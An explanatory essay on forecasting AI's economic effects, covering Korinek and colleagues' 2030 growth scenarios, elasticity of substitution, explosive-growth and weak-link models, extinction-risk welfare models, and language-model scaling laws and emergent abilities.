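The 0.6 is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of tasks that AI can affect, $d$ is the fraction of that work actually done with AI, and $a$ is the productivity gain where people use it, measured as a logarithm. An $a$ of 0.45 means a gain of 57%.

Korinek and colleagues took many of the other inputs from ordinary times. They measured how often people change occupations with the same 2010–2019 US survey data they used to set the model's job-finding rate. About one in seven people who found work moved between cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all other occupations. For research, they used estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that new ideas are getting harder to find. Those estimates imply that a permanent 10% increase in research input eventually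 raises the stock of ideas by only about 3.4%.

They set the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily the economy replaces one task with another when costs change, and a value of 0.5 makes tasks fairly hard to replace. The evidence for this value is thin, because it comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The choice of value matters much more when the cost changes are large.

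The values of $m$ and $d$ for mid-2026 are loosely based on data. Korinek and colleagues estimated from the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that AI affects 14% of tasks. Surveys found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues chose 10% for the fraction of affected work done with AI.

The values for 2030 are assumptions:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
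|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Fraction of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Result in 2030** | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
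| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Its inputs multiply to a TFP gain of 0.72%, but over six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, $m$, $d$ and $a$ are each between 2.5 and 3 times as large, so their product is 20 times as large. GDP rises by much more than TFP because higher returns attract investment, which leaves the economy with 56% more capital than it would have without AI.

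The 15% growth rate also depends on the assumed timing. Korinek and colleagues assume that $m$ and $d$ follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off. In the extreme scenario, the share of all work done with AI rises from 17% at the start of 2029 to 30% a year later. An economy will grow very fast if AI takes over another 13% of all work in a single year and more than doubles productivity on it. Korinek and colleagues call the resulting growth unprecedented, although the US economy grew faster in 1941–1943.

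It should be possible to tell the scenarios apart before 2030. On the same curves, AI's share of all work rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2% at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. This share will be hard to measure accurately, since even the starting value is partly a judgement.

### How far off could the results be?

The approximation adds little error at this scale. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 15.5%, while the exact equations give 13.0%, to which faster research adds 0.4 points. But the gap widens as AI becomes more useful. Another study by Anthropic researchers, based on conversations with Claude, estimated $a$ at 1.6, a fivefold gain in productivity. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that. If $a$ were 1.6 in the extreme scenario, Hulten's approximation would give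 a TFP gain of 33% and the exact equations 23%.

Errors in the inputs matter more. If $m$, $d$ and $a$ in the substantial scenario are all too high by a factor of 1.5, the TFP gain is about 1% instead of 3%. If they are all too low by the same factor, the gain is about 11%.

Another uncertain assumption, about the supply of capital, can roughly double the forecast effect on GDP and change whether the average worker gains or loses. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return to capital, partly because companies can build data centres within a year or two and borrow for them worldwide. If it grew by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9% lower. If capital were available without limit at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI and the average wage 30% higher.

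None of this gives a probability for 15% growth. Estimating one would require judging how likely each assumed input is and how likely they are to occur together. Suppose $m$, $d$ and $a$ each have a 10% chance of reaching their extreme values. If they are independent, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. If a single breakthrough would cause all three, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

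Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, followed by quick adoption. Self-improvement is a plausible common cause because it could raise both the range of tasks AI can do and the gain on each. Adoption is less closely linked to self-improvement, because companies may be slow to use even excellent systems.

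Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how widely people would use it, and how much time it would save. They then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, and about a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply 10% or more. That share isn't the probability of extreme growth, because nobody was asked to forecast growth and many answers seem hard to trust. For example, about 30% of respondents thought that AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it.

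### Changing the labour market

Korinek and colleagues rightly allow for workers finding new jobs less easily than they did in the 2010s. Their model has a parameter for how effectively unemployed people search for work outside their old group of occupations. The 2010–2019 data imply that such searches are 17% as effective as searches within the group. They keep 17% in the modest scenario but cut it to 8% in the substantial one and 4% in the extreme one.

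They give two reasons. The first is that AI could displace many managers and professionals, who rarely leave cognitive work. Only 10% of them do so when they find a job after unemployment, compared with 28% of sales and office workers, and a parameter fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 9%. The second is that switching is probably harder when a large part of the workforce tries to do it at once, often for jobs that don't exist yet. The direction of the change is convincing, but its size is a guess because there is no good historical example.

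They also depart from history in how they treat new kinds of work. Between 1947 and 1987, the economy created new tasks for people about as fast as it automated old ones. From 1987 to 2017, it created about half as many as it automated. The modest scenario continues the recent pattern, while the extreme scenario assumes no new tasks.

People who keep their jobs rarely take pay cuts, and their pay records suggest that about 90% of the gap between the actual wage and the market-clearing wage remains after a year. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that 50% remains in every scenario, because pay cuts became common in the crises of 2009 and 2020, when the shocks were large and visible. Using 90% would raise unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario from 18% to 24%, but it would put these workers' wages 3% above the path without AI instead of 11.5% below it.

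These changes are a sensible response to the Lucas critique, since people will probably behave differently in an economy that AI is transforming. But they mostly affect who gains and who loses. Changing the wage assumption from 50% to 90% lowers GDP in the extreme scenario by only about three percentage points.

### What the scenarios leave out

Some of the omissions make the scenarios too optimistic. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, financial crises, ordinary recessions, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development.

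Leaving out fast progress in robotics has the opposite effect. In the model, AI can eventually do all cognitive work, which is 62% of the total, but it never does physical work. Cheap and capable robots would remove that limit, and growth could then exceed even the extreme scenario. This is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

The economists who reviewed the model disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. More than one argued that Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

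That last criticism is hard to dismiss, because even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. In the model, AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which increases research budgets, and new ideas don't make AI better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. They treat any gains from self-improving AI as already included in $a$, the productivity gain they chose for each scenario. The process most likely to cause 15% growth therefore enters the model only as an assumption about 2030, with no equation for how fast it would happen or whether it would stop.

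## Growth forecasts when automation changes how the economy grows

The elasticity of substitution between tasks has little effect on forecasts of small changes and an enormous effect on forecasts of large ones. Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that AI makes $g$ times cheaper, while every other cost stays the same. With an elasticity of $\sigma$, the overall price level falls to

$$P = \left[0.5\,g^{\sigma-1} + 0.5\right]^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

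of what it was, and real income rises by a factor of $1/P$. (At $\sigma = 1$ the formula has to be replaced by its limit, $1/P = \sqrt{g}$.)

| Tasks become cheaper by a factor of | Income if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ×1.05 | ×1.05 | ×1.05 | ×1.05 |
| 2 | ×1.36 | ×1.37 | ×1.41 | ×1.50 |
| 10 | ×2.1 | ×2.3 | ×3.2 | ×5.5 |
| 100 | ×2.5 | ×3.3 | ×10 | ×50 |
| infinity | ×2.7 | ×4 | no limit | no limit |

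If AI makes the tasks 100 times cheaper and $\sigma$ is 0.5, they account for only 9% of spending, so making them even cheaper would hardly help anyone. If $\sigma$ is 2, people switch to the cheaper tasks, which then account for 99% of spending.

In the top row, the income gains range from 4.8% to 5.0%. US growth typically varies by almost two percentage points from year to year, so nobody could estimate $\sigma$ from differences that small. Two economists could agree about the historical growth record and still disagree by a factor of 15 about the effect of a hundredfold fall in costs.

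### Estimating the elasticity

Spending shares are more informative than income. If some tasks become $g$ times cheaper, the ratio of spending on them to spending on everything else changes by a factor of $g^{\sigma-1}$. In the example, a 1.1-fold fall in the cost of those tasks moves their share of spending from 50% to 48.8% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and to 52.4% if $\sigma$ is 2. Economists can measure a difference of that size, but shares also move for other reasons. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that capital's share of US business income rose from 33% to 42% between 2000 and 2023.

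Computers are a good test because their cost has fallen so far. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This suggests an elasticity below 1. But the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, so an economist with data only from that boom could easily have concluded that it was above 1.

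Most formal estimates of the elasticity of substitution are for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review with a mean estimate of 0.3 and two recent studies that found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the figures also include the effect of firms giving more tasks to machines. They settle on 0.3.

The difference between 0.3 and 0.7 matters a lot for AI. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. Their formula for the effect on output is

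$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $s$ is the share of the economy that AI takes over. With $s = 1/3$, GDP rises by just under a fifth if $\sigma$ is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and by about 160% if it is 0.7.

In this calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks and raised output there by half, GDP would rise by 78% with $\sigma = 0.3$, four times as much as when they stay idle. In the table above, people and machines do move. A pessimistic result about AI's benefits can therefore depend as much on what happens to displaced workers as on the elasticity.

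A larger problem is that all these estimates come from a period when machines could do only part of most jobs. If AI can do the rest, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour could rise well above anything in the historical data, even if tasks remain as hard to substitute for one another as they are today.

### Machines that replace workers

By one common definition, growth is explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. The term can also mean growth that accelerates without bound, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses it both ways. In the Bank of England talk *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) names self-reproducing machines and self-improving machines as two routes to faster growth.

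Today, an economy with more machines soon needs more workers to run them. Machines can multiply as output grows, but people can't, so labour holds growth back. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens if machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case, output is

$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ the number of workers, and $A$ and $B$ what each produces in a year. If people invest a share $s$ of output and a share $d$ of the machines wears out each year, growth approaches $sA - d$.

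Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the values Jones and Tonetti use. If machines produce 40% of their own value each year, roughly the US ratio of output to capital today, the economy grows by only 3% a year. If they produce 100%, it grows by 15%. Replacing workers therefore isn't enough for extreme growth, because machines must also produce much more relative to their value, or people must invest much more. But if this ratio, $A$, starts at 100% and grows by 10% a year, economic growth rises from 15% to 47% within ten years.

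The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has to be above 1, and machines have to be productive enough to more than replace the ones that wear out. They don't have to be perfect substitutes for workers.

Natural resources could still slow growth, since nobody can build more land. If resources keep a fixed share $\rho$ of income and technology improves at a rate $g_A$, Trammell and Korinek's formula for long-run growth is

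$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\rho}$$

If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year when the resource share is 5%, but by only 5% when the share is 20%. Trammell and Korinek use 5% because the current share is slightly below that. That share also comes from ordinary conditions, and it will rise as machines multiply if resources are hard to replace, much as oil's share of spending rose in the 1970s. Resources would then eventually hold back growth however good the machines were. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, since sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses.

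They also point out that full automation could arrive without further progress in AI. Suppose a robot could do any job but cost $500,000 a year, while a worker costs $60,000. If wages grow by 2% a year, people stay cheaper for 107 years, and then companies start to replace them everywhere. Growth data from that century would look normal, with no sign of the coming change.

### AI that speeds up research

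Self-improving machines could cause explosive growth if each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, so that software twice as good does twice as much research, but new ideas also get harder to find. Let $r$ be the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort permanently doubles. Growth explodes if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if $r$ is below 1.

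Small differences around 1 have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of quality takes 12 months, and twice the research effort initially produces twice the progress. If $r$ is 1.25, the next two doublings take about 10 and 9 months, and quality becomes infinite after less than eight years. If $r$ is 0.8, they take 14 and 17 months, and the tenth doubling comes after almost 25 years. (Nothing real becomes infinite, of course, so an infinite result means that the equation has stopped describing the world at some earlier point.)

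Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that $r$ is about a third for the economy as a whole, which is far too low to produce explosive growth on its own. But better AI can raise output in other industries, which can then pay for more research, and research in one field can help another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links between sectors. Growth explodes in their model if the combined technological and economic feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

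In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and only 5% of other research produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this as long as automation spread quickly enough. The result seriously challenges the view that automation must reach most of the economy before growth can take off, but it depends on recent AI trends continuing and on software research becoming fully automated.

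That second assumption has become more plausible. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years. But automating most of the work might not be enough if people remain slow at the rest.

Economists have known about this problem since at least 2019, when Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might prevent this. Trammell and Korinek expect automated production to speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but they think automated research might not do so by itself. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, AI has only a small effect on research.

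### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti's model also allows explosive growth, but it usually takes a very long time to arrive. They call tasks weak links because a shortage of any one of them limits total output. For example, a restaurant with a thousand cooks and one waiter can serve only as many meals as the waiter can carry.

They fitted their model to US data from 1950 to 2023 and estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81% over that period. Machines' productivity grew faster than people's, by 3.6 percentage points a year in US business as a whole and 9.5 points in the computer industry. Yet overall growth never sped up sharply. This is probably the best evidence that the economy can automate a great deal of work without growing much faster.

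The estimates are shaky, though, as Jones and Tonetti admit. They had no historical record of which tasks machines did, so they used estimates from ChatGPT. If tasks were automated half as fast as those estimates, the 3.6 points could be as low as 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave a gap of 5 points or more across the industries studied, while the late March version gave 3 or more.

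If AI continues the pattern for US business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about how automation ends. In the first, people must always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually drops to about 0.5%. In the second, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the third, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. All three match the historical data and remain "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", so in this model people couldn't tell from even a lifetime of additional data whether growth will explode or almost stop.

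The third ending is also very sensitive to its inputs. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback between automation, output and ideas into a single number, $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and the population grows at a rate $n$, long-run growth in income per person is

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

They estimate $\Phi$ at 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year with population growth of 1%. A value of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%. Their formula for $\Phi$ uses a long-run capital share of about 36%. Raising only that share to 38% would push $\Phi$ above 1, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. These differences in $\Phi$ would have little effect on growth for decades, because growth approaches its long-run rate so slowly.

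If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, $\Phi$ is 2.06. Growth reaches 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate, so its dates are probably too early even if AI eventually has this effect.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports much faster growth from a model called GATE, although GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks is also below 1, at about 0.6. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%.

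As a rough calculation, if AI made 30% of spending almost free and workers moved to other tasks, income would rise to about 2.5 times its current level with an elasticity of 0.6, or 1.7 times with an elasticity of 0.3. Over five years, these gains would add about 20 or 11 percentage points to annual growth, compared with less than 2 points over fifty years. Weak links limit the total gain from automating a given set of tasks, but growth could still be extreme for a few years if automation happens fast. These models therefore differ mainly in the speed of automation, and Jones and Tonetti's slow result comes largely from assuming that this speed will resemble the past.

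### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think AI's abilities are already exploding but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, although they say it isn't a forecast. (They have also bet money on a related claim.) They agree that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion, but they argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

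1. Automation happens quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. They might instead spend more on personal services, or on goods that need scarce materials.
3. Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

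The second assumption runs into the elasticity problem again. If the tasks that AI makes cheap end up with 9% of spending, as in the example with a hundredfold fall in costs, even very large improvements in them add little to GDP. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the third assumption. Automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment, which could leave the consumer market too small to reward AI companies for further innovation.

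Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. This helps catch careless forecasts. But people's sense of how rich they could plausibly become in 15 years comes from living in an economy that grows by about 2%, so it has the same weakness as a model fitted to that economy.

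The list is persuasive about growth that stays above 10% for a long time, but less so about a short burst, which doesn't seem to require all five assumptions. In Trammell and Korinek's model, machines that replace workers can cause rapid growth without automated research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which Moll and Imas cite, growth reaches 15% with a stock of ideas only 0.6% larger than without AI. The fourth assumption is also a matter of degree, since a fast-growing economy could absorb a lot of damage.

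Double-digit growth by 2041 is probably unlikely, but the claim that it is "extremely unlikely" needs more support. If all five assumptions were necessary and each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five would be 3%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. But the assumptions aren't independent, because fast automation would make automated research more likely, and we can't tell from past growth data how closely they are linked.

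### Growth models with extinction risk

The weak links that slow growth can also make losses worse. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could do great harm by using AI to damage a single essential part of the economy, such as the financial system. The formula at the start of this section also applies to losses. If half of all tasks became ten times more expensive, income would fall by 45% with an elasticity of 2 but by 77% with an elasticity of 0.5. An economist who assumes a low elasticity to argue against explosive growth should therefore worry more about severe disruption.

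Standard growth models leave out extinction, since they assume there will always be people to consume the output. Charles Jones and others have built models that include it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future in which AI makes everyone rich with several in which AI takes over and people die out, either immediately or later. They ask how much risk a planner who cares about human welfare would accept for faster growth.

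The answer depends on how much extra happiness great wealth can bring. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times a year's consumption, and extinction has a value of zero. If AI would multiply everyone's consumption by $G$ but might kill everyone first, it is worth the risk as long as the chance of extinction is below

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{u(1)}{u(G)}$$

where $u$ is the value of a year at a given level of consumption, with today's level set to 1. The table compares logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, with a standard bounded form that has a risk aversion of 2.

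| Consumption rises by a factor of | Highest acceptable risk, unbounded utility | Highest acceptable risk, bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 14% |

If utility is unbounded, a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk, but if it is bounded, being a million times richer is hardly better than being ten times richer, so the acceptable risk stops rising. Growiec and Prettner use a much more detailed model and find, as Jones did in 2024, that the gains from abundance can outweigh the risk of extinction only if utility is unbounded. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to build the AI at all.

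Economists can use these models to calculate how much risk would be acceptable, but not to estimate the actual risk. Nobody can estimate it from economic data, because humanity survived and AI had not taken over in every year the data cover. Growiec and Prettner have to take the probability from outside their model, just as they take their growth rate after full automation, 20–30% a year, from Moore's Law, the historical trend in computing power.

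The models' results depend heavily on the assumed probability of extinction. With logarithmic utility and the same value of life, people should be willing to give up 45% of their consumption permanently to remove a one-off extinction risk of 10%, but only 5.8% for a risk of 1% and 0.6% for a risk of 0.1%. Bounded utility gives nearly the same figures for the two smaller risks, so the disagreement there is almost entirely about the probability.

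Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. That seems right for a risk of 1% or 0.1%, provided the spending would reduce the risk, a condition Nordhaus also raised about asteroids. At one in a million, however, the same calculation justifies spending only 0.0006% of consumption.

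## Scaling laws: from computing power to loss to abilities

The growth models in the last two sections take AI's future abilities as an input. One way to estimate those abilities is from computing power, because developers know roughly how much they will have in the next year or two. A scaling law can predict a model's error from that amount, often very accurately. It is much harder to predict from the error which tasks the model will be able to do.

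### The equation

A language model reads text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.53 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 1.97 means about 14%. The basic scaling law is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

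Here $C$ is the computation used in training, which researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ sets how far above the floor small models are, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that gap shrinks as computation increases. If $\alpha$ is 0.18, ten times as much computation removes about a third of the gap.

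To fit the equation, developers train many small models, record the loss of each, and search for the values of $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ that bring the curve closest to the results. With the right $E$, a plot of $\ln(L-E)$ against $\ln C$ is a straight line, which they extend to make the forecast. The floor, $E$, is hard to estimate because the losses of small models are so far above it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left it out and still got an excellent fit, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper noted that the curve had to flatten eventually, but found no sign of this in its data.

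These forecasts can work far outside the fitted range. The Marin project trained Delphi, a family of open language models, partly to test this. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one of the models, the project registered its forecast of the largest model's final loss before training that model with $10^{23}$ FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the training run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. With a floor of 1.82 and an $\alpha$ of 0.18, that error is equivalent to misjudging the computation by about 10%.

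### How fitting choices changed the answer

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into making the model larger. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. This advice influenced the design of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model in their study had less than a hundredth as many.

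Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for a tenfold increase in computation. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same computation with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla clearly beat it on a wide range of tests.

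*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two studies disagreed. It reproduces the older result and then corrects the method step by step. The table shows the exponent $a$ in the rule that the best model size grows as $C^a$, and $R^2$, which measures how well the rule fits (1 is perfect).

| Method | $a$ | $R^2$ |
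|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The first exponent implies that 1,000 times the computation makes the best model 320 times larger, while the last implies 31 times. The first fit looked reliable, with the highest $R^2$ of the four and a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for the exponent. All the mistakes affected small models more than large ones, so they changed the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. For example, leaving out the last layer understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also traced much of the disagreement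 to how the 2020 study counted parameters in small models.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own equation then needed a correction. In one of their three methods, they fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and fitted the equation again. They got noticeably different values, mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original study's lead authors confirmed. The table shows the loss that each version predicts.

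| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's computation | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited computation | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original and the re-fit predict almost the same loss for a small model, but their predictions diverge as computation increases. Reaching the loss that the original predicts for Chinchilla takes about ten times as much computation under the re-fit. The loss that the original predicts for 100 times Chinchilla's computation is slightly below the lowest loss the re-fit allows at any scale, although the estimate of that minimum has a standard error of 0.03.

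The original study also reported far too narrow an interval for the exponent $a$, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The practical advice didn't depend on this fit. The re-fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as did the study's other two methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the advice holds up under a variety of changes.

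Newer equations have the same problem. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla equation with an alternative on one set of training runs. Both fit well, with $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.998, but the Chinchilla equation had about three times the alternative's error when extrapolated to bigger models.

### A task with 100 steps

Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't show which tasks a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

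Suppose also that each tenfold increase in computation halves the chance of a mistake.

| Computation | Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 61% |

The models improve at a steady rate, but someone who tried the smallest one on 100 tasks would almost certainly see no successes and might conclude that it lacked the ability. Forecasts are also very sensitive to small errors in the middle of the table. If a forecaster expects mistakes on 1% of steps and the true figure is 2%, she predicts 37% success and sees 13%.

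This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. If a model with 90% accuracy per step learned to catch and fix nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step would rise to 99% and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 0.003% to 37%, possibly with no increase in training computation.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that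 the model's design might be the reason, but Google later beat chance with PaLM, a larger model of broadly the same design.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden ability to add, for the same reason as in the 100-step task. When they gave partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

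This explains many of the examples but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

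For a forecaster, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A smooth score can give her early warning that an ability is coming, but she still has to know what score is enough to finish the task. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six emergent tasks improved well before accuracy did, but they couldn't predict when accuracy would jump. If people can use only finished work, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and the jump in usefulness is real.

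In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed an equation that allows for changes of direction by smoothly joining several power laws at points called breaks. They report that it extrapolates quite accurately and often needs only a few breaks. However, with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, and data from well before a break can't show that one is coming. Suppose a model's error has been falling as $C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Over the next thousandfold increase in computation, the error will halve if the pattern continues but fall by 87% if the exponent changes to $-0.3$, and the existing data fit both possibilities equally well.

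### Testing forecasts of task performance

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used results on 46 tasks from an earlier study to examine how often task scores follow a simple curve as models' loss falls. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the rest, scores changed direction, jumped, were very noisy, had no clear trend, or got worse as models improved.

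Small changes to a test could also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices and different models.

Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves but didn't predict the scores of new models, so the 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. The models were also small, with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so some were probably too weak for the harder tasks.

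Tests of actual forecasts look better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that standard S-shaped curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. A neural network trained on the past results of many models reduced the average error to 2.0 points.

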